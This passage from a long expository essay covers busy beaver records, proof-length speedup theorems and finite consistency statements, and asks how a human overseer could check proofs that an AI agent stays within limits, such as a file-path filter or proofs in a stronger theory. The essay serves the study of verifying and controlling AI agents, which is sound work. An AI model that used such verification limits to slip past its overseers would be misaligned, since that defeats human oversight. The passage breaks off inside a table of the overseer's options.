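- If b = 2c, the machine reaches (a + 2, 3c + 2) after exactly 2a + 3c² + 12c + 11 steps.
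- If b = 2c + 1 and a is at least 1, it reaches (a − 1, 3c + 3) after exactly 3c² + 12c + 5 steps.

Once someone has proved these rules for all a and c, a simulator can apply them instead of running the steps. Antihydra reaches (0, 4) after 11 steps, (2, 8) after another 47 and (4, 14) after another 111. Each application makes the second block about one and a half times as long, so a thousand applications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, cover more than 10^350 steps.

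Even an accelerated simulator can be too slow. In May 2022 Pavel Kropitz announced a six-state machine that halts after more than 10^1,292,913,985 steps. The software engineer Shawn Ligocki estimated in the mailing-list thread *BB(6,2) > 1.7 x 10^646_456_993* (2022) that confirming this by accelerated simulation would take seven years. Eight hours later Ligocki had confirmed it by hand, concluding that the machine halts with exactly 2^(2^31) ones on its tape, a number with about 646 million digits.

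Later records need a notation for towers of exponents. 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens, and 10↑↑15 is a tower of fifteen. Kropitz found a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑15 steps before halting. The rule it applies next depends on the remainder when a tower-sized number is divided by 3. Such a number has too many digits to write out, but its remainder is easy to find because the remainders of successive powers repeat. For instance, every even power of 2 leaves remainder 1, so 2^(2^31) does too.

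A contributor known as mxdys set the current record in June 2025 with a six-state machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, so S(6) must be at least this large. The arrows are evaluated from right to left, and the decimal comes from an extension of the notation. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that even the tower of exponents would not fit in the universe.

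Runs of this length can't be checked by simulation, so the argument is the only evidence available. Ligocki (2022), in *BB(6, 2) > 4^4^4^4^4^7*, asked readers to check one such calculation carefully, since an arithmetic error could have changed the number of 4s in the tower. The record list is also a selected sample. It omits any six-state machine that halts after a comparably long run that nobody knows how to accelerate, because nobody knows that the machine halts.

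### Six-state machines that nobody can settle

The same kind of reduction leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to examine. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of unsettled machines had 1,303 entries, or about one in 25 million. If equivalent machines are counted once, there were 608, down from 964 on 8 September. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

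Some of the remaining machines may only need more work. Others, which the community calls Cryptids, halt only if some hard-looking mathematical problem has a particular answer. One Cryptid, Antihydra, halts if b is ever odd when a is 0. Every even b adds 2 to a and every odd b subtracts 1, so to halt, Antihydra would at some point need more than twice as many odd values as even ones. If parity behaved like a coin toss, a would grow by about a half per application on average. On that assumption, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than 1 in 10^224,394,394. But b follows a fixed rule much like the Collatz rule, and nobody can prove that its parity behaves like a coin toss. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that bad probabilistic models can predict halting with certainty for machines that provably run forever.

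John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle every generalised Collatz problem. His result leaves open whether there is a proof for Antihydra. Several Cryptids probably halt, and another has an estimated two in five chance of halting.

Dos Santos and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that conjectures rules for a machine from its run and proves them in Lean. It found and proved rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Whether each machine halts is now a precise question about a short arithmetic rule, but the answers are still unknown. The team provisionally classes all eleven as Cryptids, though its definition is broader than the community's, which also requires the arithmetic problem to be hard.

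Acceleration only makes replay faster, so it can't by itself show that a machine never halts. Andrew Ducharme applied the known rules of another six-state machine about 33 trillion times without reaching a halt, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1LC 1RC0LD 1LA0RB 1LB1LE 1RF0LA 0RE*, a page named after the machine's rule table. Someone would still have to find an invariant of the rules to show that the machine runs forever.

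### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

Some machines run forever, but the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot prove that they do. For example, one can build a machine that goes through every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

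Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this kind in 2016, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest had 432. In the autumn of 2026 several people, most of them working with ChatGPT or Claude, halved that number within a month. The smallest on record has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and used Claude to formalise the result in Rocq. His machine searches for contradictions in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the two theories prove the same machines non-halting.

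Unprovable cases may start well below 215 states. We know only that they start above five, since the five-state proof can be formalised in ZF. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF already fails to determine the busy beaver value at 20 states, and that Peano arithmetic fails at 10.

Even the 215-state machine has a short proof that it never halts, if we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent.

### From small machines to AI agents

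The percentages don't apply to AI agents. The census counts every machine equally, and most small machines do almost nothing. About 97% of the five-state machines halt or enter a detectable loop within 130 steps, so they would be useless as agents. The machines also start on a blank tape, so each result covers a single run, not every input. The automatic methods succeed because the tapes contain simple repeating patterns. A trained network's internal activity may have structure that a proof could use, but a census of random rule tables is no evidence that it does.

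For AI agents too, neither the length of a run nor the size of a program is a good guide to how hard a proof will be. An agent is also large enough to simulate any of the machines above. If a user asked it to run Antihydra until it halts, nobody could then prove whether the agent, given unlimited time and memory, would finish.

But an overseer may not need to know that. Suppose every file operation the agent attempts must pass through a small program that rejects any path outside the agent's own folder, and the agent cannot alter this program. A proof that the small program works correctly then shows that the agent never deletes a file elsewhere, even while it is running Antihydra.

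## How much can a stronger theory shorten a proof?

For some statements, adding one axiom to a theory can shorten the shortest proof by more than any computable function can bound. This is true even of statements the weaker theory already proves, unlike the case of the 215-state machine, where ZFC had no proof to shorten. Logicians call the gap between a statement's shortest proofs in the weaker and stronger theories a speedup. A large speedup could give an overseer a one-page proof in place of one too long to write down. But most of the statements known to gain this much don't resemble safety claims, and for a run of t steps, no axiom can save more than the work of replaying the run.

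### A sentence about its own proofs

Kurt Gödel announced the first result of this kind in 1936, in a two-page paper that contained no proof. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) explains that he compared Peano arithmetic, whose variables stand for numbers, with second-order arithmetic, which also has variables for sets of numbers, then with third-order arithmetic, and so on. He claimed that each theory in this series has theorems whose proofs the next theory shortens by more than any computable function allows. Gödel measured a proof's length in steps, or lines. Most later authors count symbols, which makes the argument easier.

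The usual example is a variant of the sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic for reasoning about proofs, and let N be a large number, such as 10^100. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "G has no proof in T with fewer than N symbols".

1. G is true. Suppose G had a proof with fewer than N symbols. Checking a proof is a finite computation, so T could prove by replay that this string is a proof of G. That contradicts G, so T would prove both G and its negation, which is impossible because T is consistent.
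2. T proves G. There are only finitely many strings with fewer than N symbols, and none of them is a proof of G. Checking them one at a time gives a proof in T.
3. Every proof of G in T has at least N symbols, because that is what G means and G is true.

The proof in step 2 is very long, since an alphabet of 50 symbols has about 50^N strings to check, but shorter proofs exist. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) gives bounds on finite consistency statements, which claim that a theory has no contradiction up to some length. These bounds imply that for Peano arithmetic, ZFC and many other theories, G has a proof of length polynomial in N. For N = 10^100, even that proof is far too long to write down.

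If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the argument in step 1 becomes a proof of G in the stronger theory, because it used no other fact that T cannot prove. The same argument works for any number in place of N, so we can prove the general statement once, with a variable n, and then substitute N. The general proof has a fixed length, and the substitution adds about log N symbols, or a few hundred for N = 10^100. The counter that adds 2 at every step had a short proof for the same reason.

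T can also prove, in about log N symbols, that G has a proof in T. Either T is inconsistent and proves everything, including G, or T is consistent and the check in step 2 succeeds. So even without the new axiom, there is a short proof that a long proof of G exists. To conclude G itself, the overseer has to assume that what T proves is true.

In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi published a version of steps 1 to 3, verified by the proof checker Lean, in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. They measure a proof by its Gödel number, the whole number that encodes it. In their coding, a proof of n symbols has a Gödel number of roughly 2^n. Their bound can be any function that can be suitably defined in arithmetic. One example is a sentence whose proofs all have Gödel numbers larger than a power tower of a billion twos.

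### Any unprovable axiom gives a speedup

Adding axioms other than the consistency of T can also shorten proofs. In *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved a much more general theorem, with proof length measured in symbols. Let T be a theory whose proofs a machine can check, and let A be any sentence. Suppose that no program can decide which sentences T + not-A proves. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of m symbols in T + A but no proof of f(m) symbols or fewer in T.

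The proof, which Pudlák gives in a few lines, turns such a bound into a decision procedure. Suppose f did bound the speedup. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we could replace f(m) with the largest of f(0), f(1), ..., f(m). Given any sentence S, a program could then decide whether T + not-A proves S:

1. Form the sentence "A or S". T proves this sentence exactly if T + not-A proves S, because "A or S" is equivalent to "if not A, then S".
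2. Work out the length m of the obvious proof of "A or S" in T + A, which writes down the axiom A and infers "A or S" from it. This takes about as many symbols as two copies of A and one of S, plus a constant.
3. Compute f(m), and check every string of at most f(m) symbols to see whether it is a proof of "A or S" in T.
4. If one of them is, answer yes. If none is, answer no. The negative answer is correct because, by assumption, any proof of "A or S" in T would imply that there is one within the limit.

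But no program can decide T + not-A, so f cannot exist.

If T contains Robinson arithmetic, the undecidability condition holds exactly when T doesn't prove A. Robinson arithmetic is a short list of axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, without induction, and no program can decide any consistent theory that contains it. If T doesn't prove A, then T + not-A is consistent and therefore undecidable. If T does prove A, then T + not-A proves every sentence, and a program that always answers yes decides it. In that case, adding A shortens proofs very little, since one can turn any proof in T + A into a proof in T by inserting a fixed proof of A.

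The condition also fails in theories that are too weak. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no multiplication, and a program can decide which of its sentences are true. Speedup still occurs there, but only up to a computable limit. Lecture slides by the logician Fedor Pakhomov compare the usual version, which has induction, with one that replaces induction with an axiom for each k listing the possible remainders on division by k. Both versions prove every true sentence, including the sentence that every number can be divided with remainder by every y below 2^(2^n). The version with induction can prove this sentence in a number of symbols polynomial in n. The other version needs a remainder axiom for some k doubly exponential in n, and that axiom has k cases. Still, no true sentence needs a proof more than triply exponential in its length.

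Saitou and Noguchi also verified the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem in Lean, again using Gödel numbers. Using Gödel numbers instead of symbol counts doesn't affect this theorem, because a computable bound on either gives a computable bound on the other.

The theorem is of limited use to an overseer because the sentences it supplies all have the form "A or S", where A is the new axiom, and the short proof uses only A. Suppose A is "ZFC is consistent" and S is "the agent deletes no files". Anyone who accepts A can prove "A or S" in two lines, but this proof gives no information about the files. The long proof in T would at least show that S follows from not-A.

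### Steps and symbols

The proof of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem doesn't work if length means the number of steps. It relies on a program that checks every proof up to a given length, but there are infinitely many ten-step proofs, because a step can be a formula of any size. This is partly why Gödel's claim took so long to prove. Rohit Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved it for restricted languages, in which addition and multiplication are relations instead of functions. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the ordinary language of arithmetic, 58 years after Gödel's paper.

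A stronger theory can also prove a whole family of statements in a fixed number of steps when a weaker theory can't. Let G_n be the version of G with N = 2^n. Once we add the consistency axiom, we can prove the general statement and substitute n, which takes the same number of steps for every G_n. In Parikh's version of Peano arithmetic, no fixed number of steps is enough. Parikh proved that if every instance of a formula has a proof of at most k steps in that theory, then the theory also proves the general statement. So if k steps were enough for every G_n, the theory would prove the general statement, and each G_n would have a proof whose length in symbols grows only in proportion to n. But G_n needs at least 2^n symbols in that theory.

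The number of steps in a proof also depends heavily on the choice of axioms. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a contrived version of Peano arithmetic in which every theorem has a proof with the same small number of steps. Its axioms are the sentences "B and k = k", where k encodes an ordinary proof of B. A machine can recognise these axioms, and B follows from one of them in a few steps. But an overseer gains nothing, because k is about as long as the original proof, even when written in binary.

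### Trees, and a curious inference

Logicians constructed G and "A or S" to have long proofs. Harvey Friedman found an example about ordinary finite objects. A rooted tree is a branching diagram with a single starting point, like a family tree drawn downwards from one ancestor. One tree embeds in another if its vertices can be matched with vertices of the other in a way that preserves the branching, although a single edge may stretch into a longer path. Kruskal's theorem states that every infinite sequence of finite rooted trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one. Friedman's statement is a finite relative of it:

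There is a number n such that, in every sequence of n rooted trees whose k-th tree has at most k + 10 vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

Peano arithmetic proves this statement, since one could in principle take a suitable n and check every sequence. But the shortest proof in that theory has at least A(1000) symbols, where A(0) = 1 and A(n + 1) = 2^A(n). A(5) has 19,729 digits, and A(1000) is an exponential tower of a thousand twos.

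The statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, because that theory can express statements about infinite sequences of trees. Suppose that no n works. Then for every n there is a sequence of n trees in which none embeds in a later one. Only finitely many trees can occupy each position, so König's lemma gives an infinite sequence with the same property. Kruskal's theorem, which has a proof of a few pages, rules out such a sequence.

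The philosopher George Boolos gave an example in pure logic in a 1987 paper, *A Curious Inference*. In slightly simplified notation, there are five premises:

- f(n, 1) = 2.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
- 1 has property D.
- If x has property D, then so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. The first three premises make f grow extremely fast: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. The obvious proof starts from 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Lemmas can shorten the proof somewhat, but Boolos showed that any proof in a standard system of first-order logic needs at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

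In second-order logic, which can quantify over properties, the proof takes about a page. Call an object reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that passes from each x to x + 1. Induction on n, with an induction on x for each n, shows that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5). D is one of the properties that every reachable object has, so f(5, 5) has D.

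Boolos's last two premises make D an invariant, so the inference closely resembles a safety argument about a very long run. First-order logic lacks induction. If Peano arithmetic's induction axioms also cover D, it proves in one step that every number has D, and f(5, 5) is a number. An overseer who already accepts induction therefore doesn't need a stronger theory for this kind of claim. Friedman's trees are harder because induction isn't enough there, even though the overseer has it.

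### Two combinatorial axioms with opposite effects

New axioms can also have hardly any effect on the length of the proofs that matter to an overseer. The clearest comparison uses a weak theory of numbers and sets called RCA₀*, which has an axiom that 2^x always exists but allows induction only for properties that a program can decide. Consider adding one of these principles:

- Ramsey's theorem for pairs: however one colours the pairs of numbers red and blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour.
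- The chain–antichain principle: every partial order on the numbers has an infinite set in which every two elements are comparable, or an infinite set in which no two are.

Ramsey's theorem implies the chain–antichain principle, because one can colour the comparable pairs red and the others blue. Neither principle lets RCA₀* prove any new statements in the class ∀Π⁰₃, which includes run claims and all-inputs claims. Leszek Kołodziejczyk, Tin Lok Wong and Keita Yokoyama proved that Ramsey's theorem nevertheless gives a non-elementary speedup on some of these statements, meaning that no fixed-height tower of exponentials bounds it. *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (Kowalik, 2025) shows that the chain–antichain principle gives no such speedup, because a polynomial-time program can translate any proof of a ∀Π⁰₃ statement from RCA₀* and the principle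 into a proof from RCA₀* alone, with at most a polynomial increase in symbols.

The difference comes from how quickly each theory can prove that infinite sets have large finite subsets. In RCA₀*, an infinite set is one with no largest element, and without more induction one can't prove that every such set has subsets of every finite size. Call x attainable if every infinite set has a subset of x elements. RCA₀* proves that if x is attainable, so is x^2. Adding Ramsey's theorem lets one prove that 2^x is attainable too, so repeating the argument n times gives a tower of 2s of height n.

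The reason is a classical result that one can colour the pairs from 2^(k/2) points so that no k points have all their pairs in one colour. Suppose k is attainable but 2^(k/2) is not. Then some infinite set has no subset of 2^(k/2) elements, so it is small enough to be coloured in this way. Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite subset whose pairs all have one colour. That subset can't contain k elements, which contradicts the assumption that k is attainable. For partial orders, the same argument gives nothing new, because any k(k − 1) elements already include k that are all comparable or k that are all incomparable. The argument could therefore reach only about k^2, which RCA₀* could reach anyway.

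Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, traced the speedup to the cohesive half of Ramsey's theorem. A colouring is stable if, for each x, the pairs {x, y} all have the same colour once y is large enough. The cohesive half states that every colouring is stable on some infinite set. The stable half states that every stable colouring has an infinite set whose pairs all have one colour. The cohesive half gives a non-elementary speedup, while the stable half gives at most a polynomial one for ∀Π⁰₃ statements.

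Kowalik remarks that when two theories prove the same statements of some kind, comparing their proof lengths usually gives one of these extremes. Gödel–Bernays set theory, which extends ZFC with classes (collections that may be too large to be sets), is another non-elementary case. It proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC, but Pudlák showed that some of these statements have non-elementarily shorter proofs in Gödel–Bernays.

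### Claims about an agent's run

"This agent never does X in its first t steps" is a logically simple claim because all its quantifiers are bounded. It concerns only steps up to t and traces whose code numbers are below some exponential expression in t. Stronger axioms can still greatly shorten proofs of statements this simple. Kołodziejczyk and Sun show that their non-elementary speedup occurs even on sentences whose quantifiers all have bounds built from addition, multiplication and powers of 2.

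G is also equivalent to a run claim. A program could check every string with fewer than N symbols and open the safe if it finds a proof of G in T. This program never opens the safe, but any proof of this in T has about N symbols or more. Adding the axiom that T is consistent shortens the proof to about log N symbols. So a stronger theory can greatly shorten the proof of a safety claim about a program.

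However, this program takes far more steps than even the long proof has symbols. It has to check about 50^N strings, and 10^30 steps wouldn't be enough to check every string of 18 symbols. The program can therefore finish within 10^30 steps only if N is less than 20, and for such N the theorem guarantees only that a proof in T has at least N symbols.

Replay also limits how much any axiom can shorten a proof, because it already gives a proof of roughly t^2 symbols for a run of t steps. A saving the size of a tower therefore requires a t of that size. For a run of 10^15 steps, a new axiom might still cut the shortest proof from 10^30 symbols to a page, but the speedup theorems don't show that this ever happens on runs of that length. As far as anyone knows, every run that a computer could finish may already have a short proof in Peano arithmetic.

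Claims about all inputs leave more room for savings, because replay has to cover up to 2^n inputs. If a claim has no time limit, replay does not limit the saving, and the speedup can exceed any computable function, or the weaker theory may have no proof.

These results don't establish whether a new axiom would shorten the proof of a particular safety claim. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski proof refutes the assumption that a bound holds for every theorem, so it shows only that some theorem breaks the bound. To prove that the axiom helps with a given claim, one has to show that T has no short proof of that claim. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could do this only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. Friedman's statement about trees is arguably an exception, depending on how natural one finds the number 10 in it. Even if someone proved that T has no short proof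 of a claim, an overseer wouldn't necessarily have to fall back on replay, because a stronger theory might have one. Pudlák makes the same point about P ≠ NP. If someone showed that it has no feasible proof in ZFC, adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent might still make a short proof possible.

Non-speedup theorems are more informative about individual claims because they cover every claim of a given kind. By Kowalik's theorem, an overseer working in RCA₀* cannot use the chain–antichain principle to shorten the proof of any run claim or all-inputs claim by more than a polynomial. The theorem about Ramsey's theorem for pairs gives no such information about any particular agent.

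For many safety claims, a stronger theory would probably shorten the proof very little. Ordinary induction is enough to prove the claim about the counter, and it should also be enough to prove that a small program rejects file paths outside a folder. The known examples of large speedup involve either the theory's own proofs or functions that grow extremely fast, and few programs involve either. A stronger theory is more likely to shorten proofs about an agent that acts only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Whether its actions really are safe depends on whether T's proofs can be relied on, which T itself probably cannot prove.

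## Can an overseer use a proof from a theory it does not trust?

Suppose an overseer accepts a theory S, and an AI system offers a proof of a safety claim in a stronger theory T. The time to check the proof is polynomial in its length, however strong T is. But the check shows only that the claim follows from T's axioms, which the overseer may have no reason to believe. If the claim is that something never happens, the overseer can still use the proof, provided that S proves that T has no contradiction up to a certain length. Nobody knows how often a weaker theory has a short proof of this. Researchers in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, mostly expect that there is no short proof when T is much stronger than S.

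### From a proof in T to a conclusion in S

Let the claim be that no n-bit input leads the agent to do X, and suppose the AI's proof in T has k symbols. The overseer can reason as follows:

1. If the claim is false, some n-bit input leads the agent to do X, and that run has a trace.
2. Because a trace is already a proof, T proves that the agent does X on this input. Let r be the length of that proof.
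3. T then proves both the claim and its negation, so it has a contradiction of about k + r symbols.
4. So if T has no contradiction of that length, the claim is true.

Even a weak S can carry out this argument, since it can confirm with little computation that the AI's string is a T-proof. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) describes the replay step, in which a fast program turns any trace into a proof of what the run did. A weak theory that Samuel Buss designed for reasoning about polynomial-time programs proves that the program works.

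That leaves the condition in step 4. Logicians write Con_T(m) for the statement that no proof in T of m symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction, and call it a finite consistency statement. The overseer needs to believe Con_T(m) for an m slightly above k + r, but nothing else about T. T's axioms may describe infinite sets that the overseer regards as fictions. The claim would still be true if T's shortest proof of a contradiction were a billion times longer than m.

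The AI can't avoid this condition by choosing T cleverly. If T is S plus the claim itself, the claim has a one-line proof in T. But by the same four steps, an S-proof that this T has no short contradiction is nearly an S-proof of the claim, so the overseer would have to supply the argument the AI left out.

### All inputs, or one long run

The overhead depends on m, which in turn depends on the kind of claim. The following estimates for AI agents are derived from published bounds on proof length, but are not themselves published theorems.

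The first case is a fast agent and a claim about all n-bit inputs. If the agent's running time is polynomial in n, so is the length of the trace in step 1. If the AI's proof is also of polynomial length, m is polynomial in n, whereas exhaustive replay has to cover 2^n inputs. With 320-bit prompts, runs of a million steps and an AI proof of a million symbols, replaying one run inside T takes at most about 10^12 symbols, so m is about 10^12. Running the agent on every prompt would take about 2 × 10^102 steps. If S could prove Con_T(m) in a small multiple of m symbols, the overseer would have a few terabytes to check. If the proof needed m^2 symbols, or about 10^24, it would be too long for any present computer, but still far shorter than exhaustive replay.

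If the claim is about one run of t steps, the trace in step 1 can be t steps long, so m is at least about t. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that every T-proof of Con_T(m) has at least m^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. If T contains the axioms of S, every S-proof is also a T-proof, so the bound applies to the overseer's proofs too. The length of the overseer's proof of Con_T(m) therefore grows at least as a fixed power of t, even if the AI's own proof is only a page long.

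Pudlák later raised the lower bound to about m/log^2 m for proof systems in which a proof may name an object after showing that it exists. In such a system, the overseer's proof has almost as many symbols as the run has steps, so the method saves very little on a single long run. For the counter that runs for 10^100 steps, the overseer would need an invariant provable in S, or would have to accept the full consistency of T without proof.

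### Claims that something exists

Finite consistency works for claims that something never happens because a single trace refutes such a claim if it is false. Suppose instead that T proves that some 256-bit key unlocks a file. If no key does, the obvious way for T to refute the claim is to check all 2^256 keys, so T's shortest contradiction might have more than 2^256 symbols. In that case, an S-proof of Con_T(10^12) would not help the overseer determine whether such a key exists.

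Claims of this kind need a finite reflection principle. Pudlák's version is that if T has a proof of at most n symbols that some object of limited size passes a polynomial-time check, then such an object exists. Suppose a program can write S-proofs of this principle in time polynomial in n, and T proves that every input has an object that passes the check. Pudlák shows that a program can then take any particular input and write an S-proof that the input has such an object, in time polynomial in the input's length. An overseer might want such proofs for the claim that every request has some reply that a safety filter would allow.

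Finite consistency is the special case of finite reflection in which the statement is 0 = 1. S therefore has short proofs of finite reflection only if it also has short proofs of finite consistency, and finite consistency is already a hard problem.

### How a theory proves that it has no short contradictions

Friedman's lower bound comes from a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "G has no proof in T with fewer than N symbols". If G had a proof that short, T would have a contradiction of length m, where m is polynomial in N, so G follows from Con_T(m) by a short argument. Any T-proof of G needs at least N symbols, so a T-proof of Con_T(m) can't be much shorter than that.

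Friedman also asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) of length polynomial in n, rather than the exponential length needed to check every string. In 1986 Pudlák found polynomial-length proofs for a wide class of theories, including Peano arithmetic and ZFC.

The proofs rely on partial definitions of truth. Alfred Tarski proved that T can't define truth for all the sentences of its own language. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. T then proves that the axioms are true under this definition and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of a proof with at most n symbols is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no such proof can contain it as a line. Most of Pudlák's work went into keeping the definition and the supporting proofs short.

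These proofs don't help an overseer who doubts T. As Pudlák remarks, a consistency proof in a theory that we have no prior reason to believe would be useless. But an overseer who already accepts another theory S can use short proofs of Con_T(n) in S, if there are any. S has them if it has short proofs of its own finite consistency and can prove that any contradiction in T turns into a contradiction in S that is at most polynomially longer. Emil Jeřábek used this argument for theories that S can interpret, meaning that S can redefine T's vocabulary in its own terms and prove the redefined axioms.

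Monroe shows that a weaker condition is enough when T is S plus one axiom. Buss's weak theory need only prove "if S is consistent, so is T", with no mention of proof lengths. This implication means that if T proves a contradiction, so does S. By a theorem of Rohit Parikh, Buss's theory can prove this only if it can also prove a bound on the length of the contradiction's proof in S. Here, the bound makes that proof at most polynomially longer than the one in T.

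### What S can prove about a much stronger theory

Without a result of this kind, S can still prove Con_T(m) by checking every string of up to m symbols. But m is larger than n, so this would take even more computation than running a fast agent on all 2^n inputs. S therefore needs a shorter proof to improve on exhaustive simulation.

The standard test case is the theory S + Con_S, which adds to S the axiom that S is consistent. Pudlák conjectured that S has no polynomial-length proofs of this theory's finite consistency, and also put forward two general conjectures about consistent theories that contain Buss's:

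- For every S, there is some T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n).
- S has no such proofs for any T that proves Con_S.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic, Ulphia, who accepts only a weak theory S and considers consistency meaningful only up to some feasible length. If the conjectures hold, any S-proof we show her rules out only contradictions in Peano arithmetic that are much shorter than the proof itself. She could read the whole proof and still think it worthwhile to look for a slightly longer contradiction.

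Proving either conjecture would show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Con_T(n) is the claim that none of exponentially many strings is a proof of a contradiction in T, so it has the same form as a claim that a program is safe on every input. If NP = coNP, every true claim of this form has a short certificate. Pudlák uses those certificates to build a single theory with polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T.

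The weaker conjecture is true if and only if no propositional proof system is optimal. A system is optimal if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) lists the existence of an optimal system as an open question, which Jan Krajíček and Pudlák raised in 1989. If one exists, there is a single sound theory with short finite consistency proofs for every consistent theory an AI might propose, so an overseer would need to accept only that theory.

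Monroe connects the question to the busy beaver problem. The connection uses a theory made by adding two axioms to Buss's weak theory, one saying that 2^x always exists and one giving the true busy beaver value for k states. No optimal system exists if and only if every sound S lacks polynomial-length finite consistency proofs for this theory once k is large enough. This is because a machine with enough states can search for contradictions in any given theory, as the 215-state machine does for ZF. A large enough busy beaver value settles whether that search halts, so it proves that theory consistent.

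### Stronger axioms that cost little

Pavel Hrubeš showed that adding an axiom S can't prove doesn't always make proofs of finite consistency long. Let S be a finitely axiomatized theory that can code finite sequences, and let T be any consistent theory containing S. Hrubeš constructs a true sentence H that even T doesn't prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs that S + H has no contradiction up to length n. H states that for every T-proof of H of length L, there is an S-proof of not-H of length at most 2^L.

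1. Suppose S + H has a contradiction of length about n. Then S has a proof of not-H of about that length.
2. There are fewer than n strings short enough to have 2^L below n. S can check that none of them is a T-proof of H, in a number of symbols polynomial in n.
3. Any T-proof of H is therefore so long that the proof of not-H in step 1 is within the limit that H allows. So H is true.
4. S can carry out this reasoning, so it has a proof of H as well as of not-H, and both are of polynomial length. But S has short proofs that it has no contradiction of that length.

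H is an artificial axiom, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) studies a natural one called slow consistency, which is weaker than the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Fragment x of Peano arithmetic allows induction only for formulas up to complexity level x. Let F be a certain function for which Peano arithmetic can prove that F(x) has a value for each particular x, but which grows too fast for it to prove this for all x at once. Slow consistency states that whenever F(x) has a value, fragment x is consistent.

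Peano arithmetic does not prove slow consistency. But it has polynomial-length proofs that Peano arithmetic plus slow consistency has no contradiction of up to n symbols. A weak theory proves that no such contradiction exists whenever F(n) has a value, and Peano arithmetic has short proofs that F(n) has a value for each particular n. The method can't refute Pudlák's conjecture, because the first of these steps fails when ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency.

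An overseer that tries to reach a much stronger theory through a series of small extensions faces two obstacles. The first is proof length. Pudlák shows that if R has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. But the polynomials compound, so if each link squares the length, ten links turn n into n^1024. The second is the number of steps. Freund and Pakhomov give a new proof that the ordinary consistency of Peano arithmetic amounts to slow consistency iterated ε₀ times, where ε₀ is an infinite ordinal, so no finite chain of slow consistency steps reaches ordinary consistency.

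### Short proofs without a general guarantee

Even if S has short proofs of Con_T(n) for every n, the overseer may be unable to prove that it does. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, distinguishes three properties: short proofs exist, a program can write them in polynomial time, and a weak theory can prove that the program always succeeds. For many finitely axiomatised theories, including fragments of Peano arithmetic, all three hold for the theory's proofs of its own finite consistency. The third fails for S-proofs of the finite consistency of S + Con_S. There is no sequence of strings for which S + Con_S can prove that, for every n, the nth string is an S-proof of Con_{S + Con_S}(n). If it could, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

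*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) generalises this to "certified simulation". Suppose a base theory B proves that S has a proof of Con_T(n) for every n above some starting point. Then B also proves "if S is consistent, so is T". The argument again uses replay. If T had a contradiction, S could check it and prove that Con_T(n) is false for some n. By the certificate, S would also prove Con_T(n), so S would be inconsistent. The argument doesn't use the lengths of the proofs, so the result holds even if the certificate allows proofs of any length.

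A fixed theory can therefore certify very little about ever stronger ones. For the theories that state busy beaver values, Monroe proves that any fixed sound base can certify only finitely many values of k. If it could certify infinitely many, its theorems would give correct upper bounds on busy beaver values, which could be used to decide which programs halt. The individual short proofs could still exist. Monroe had earlier conjectured that they exist exactly when a modest theory proves that S's consistency implies T's, but Hrubeš's sentence refuted that.

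The lack of a certificate matters less when an overseer has only one claim to settle, because the AI can supply an S-proof of Con_T(m) for the m in question, and the overseer can check it like any other S-proof. But the overseer can't prove in S that such proofs will always be available, so it has to keep asking for them.

### The overseer's options

| Option | What the overseer must accept beyond S | Cost in proof length |
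|---|---|---|
| Add Con_T to S as an axiom | That T is consistent | About log m extra symbols, plus the check of the AI's proof |
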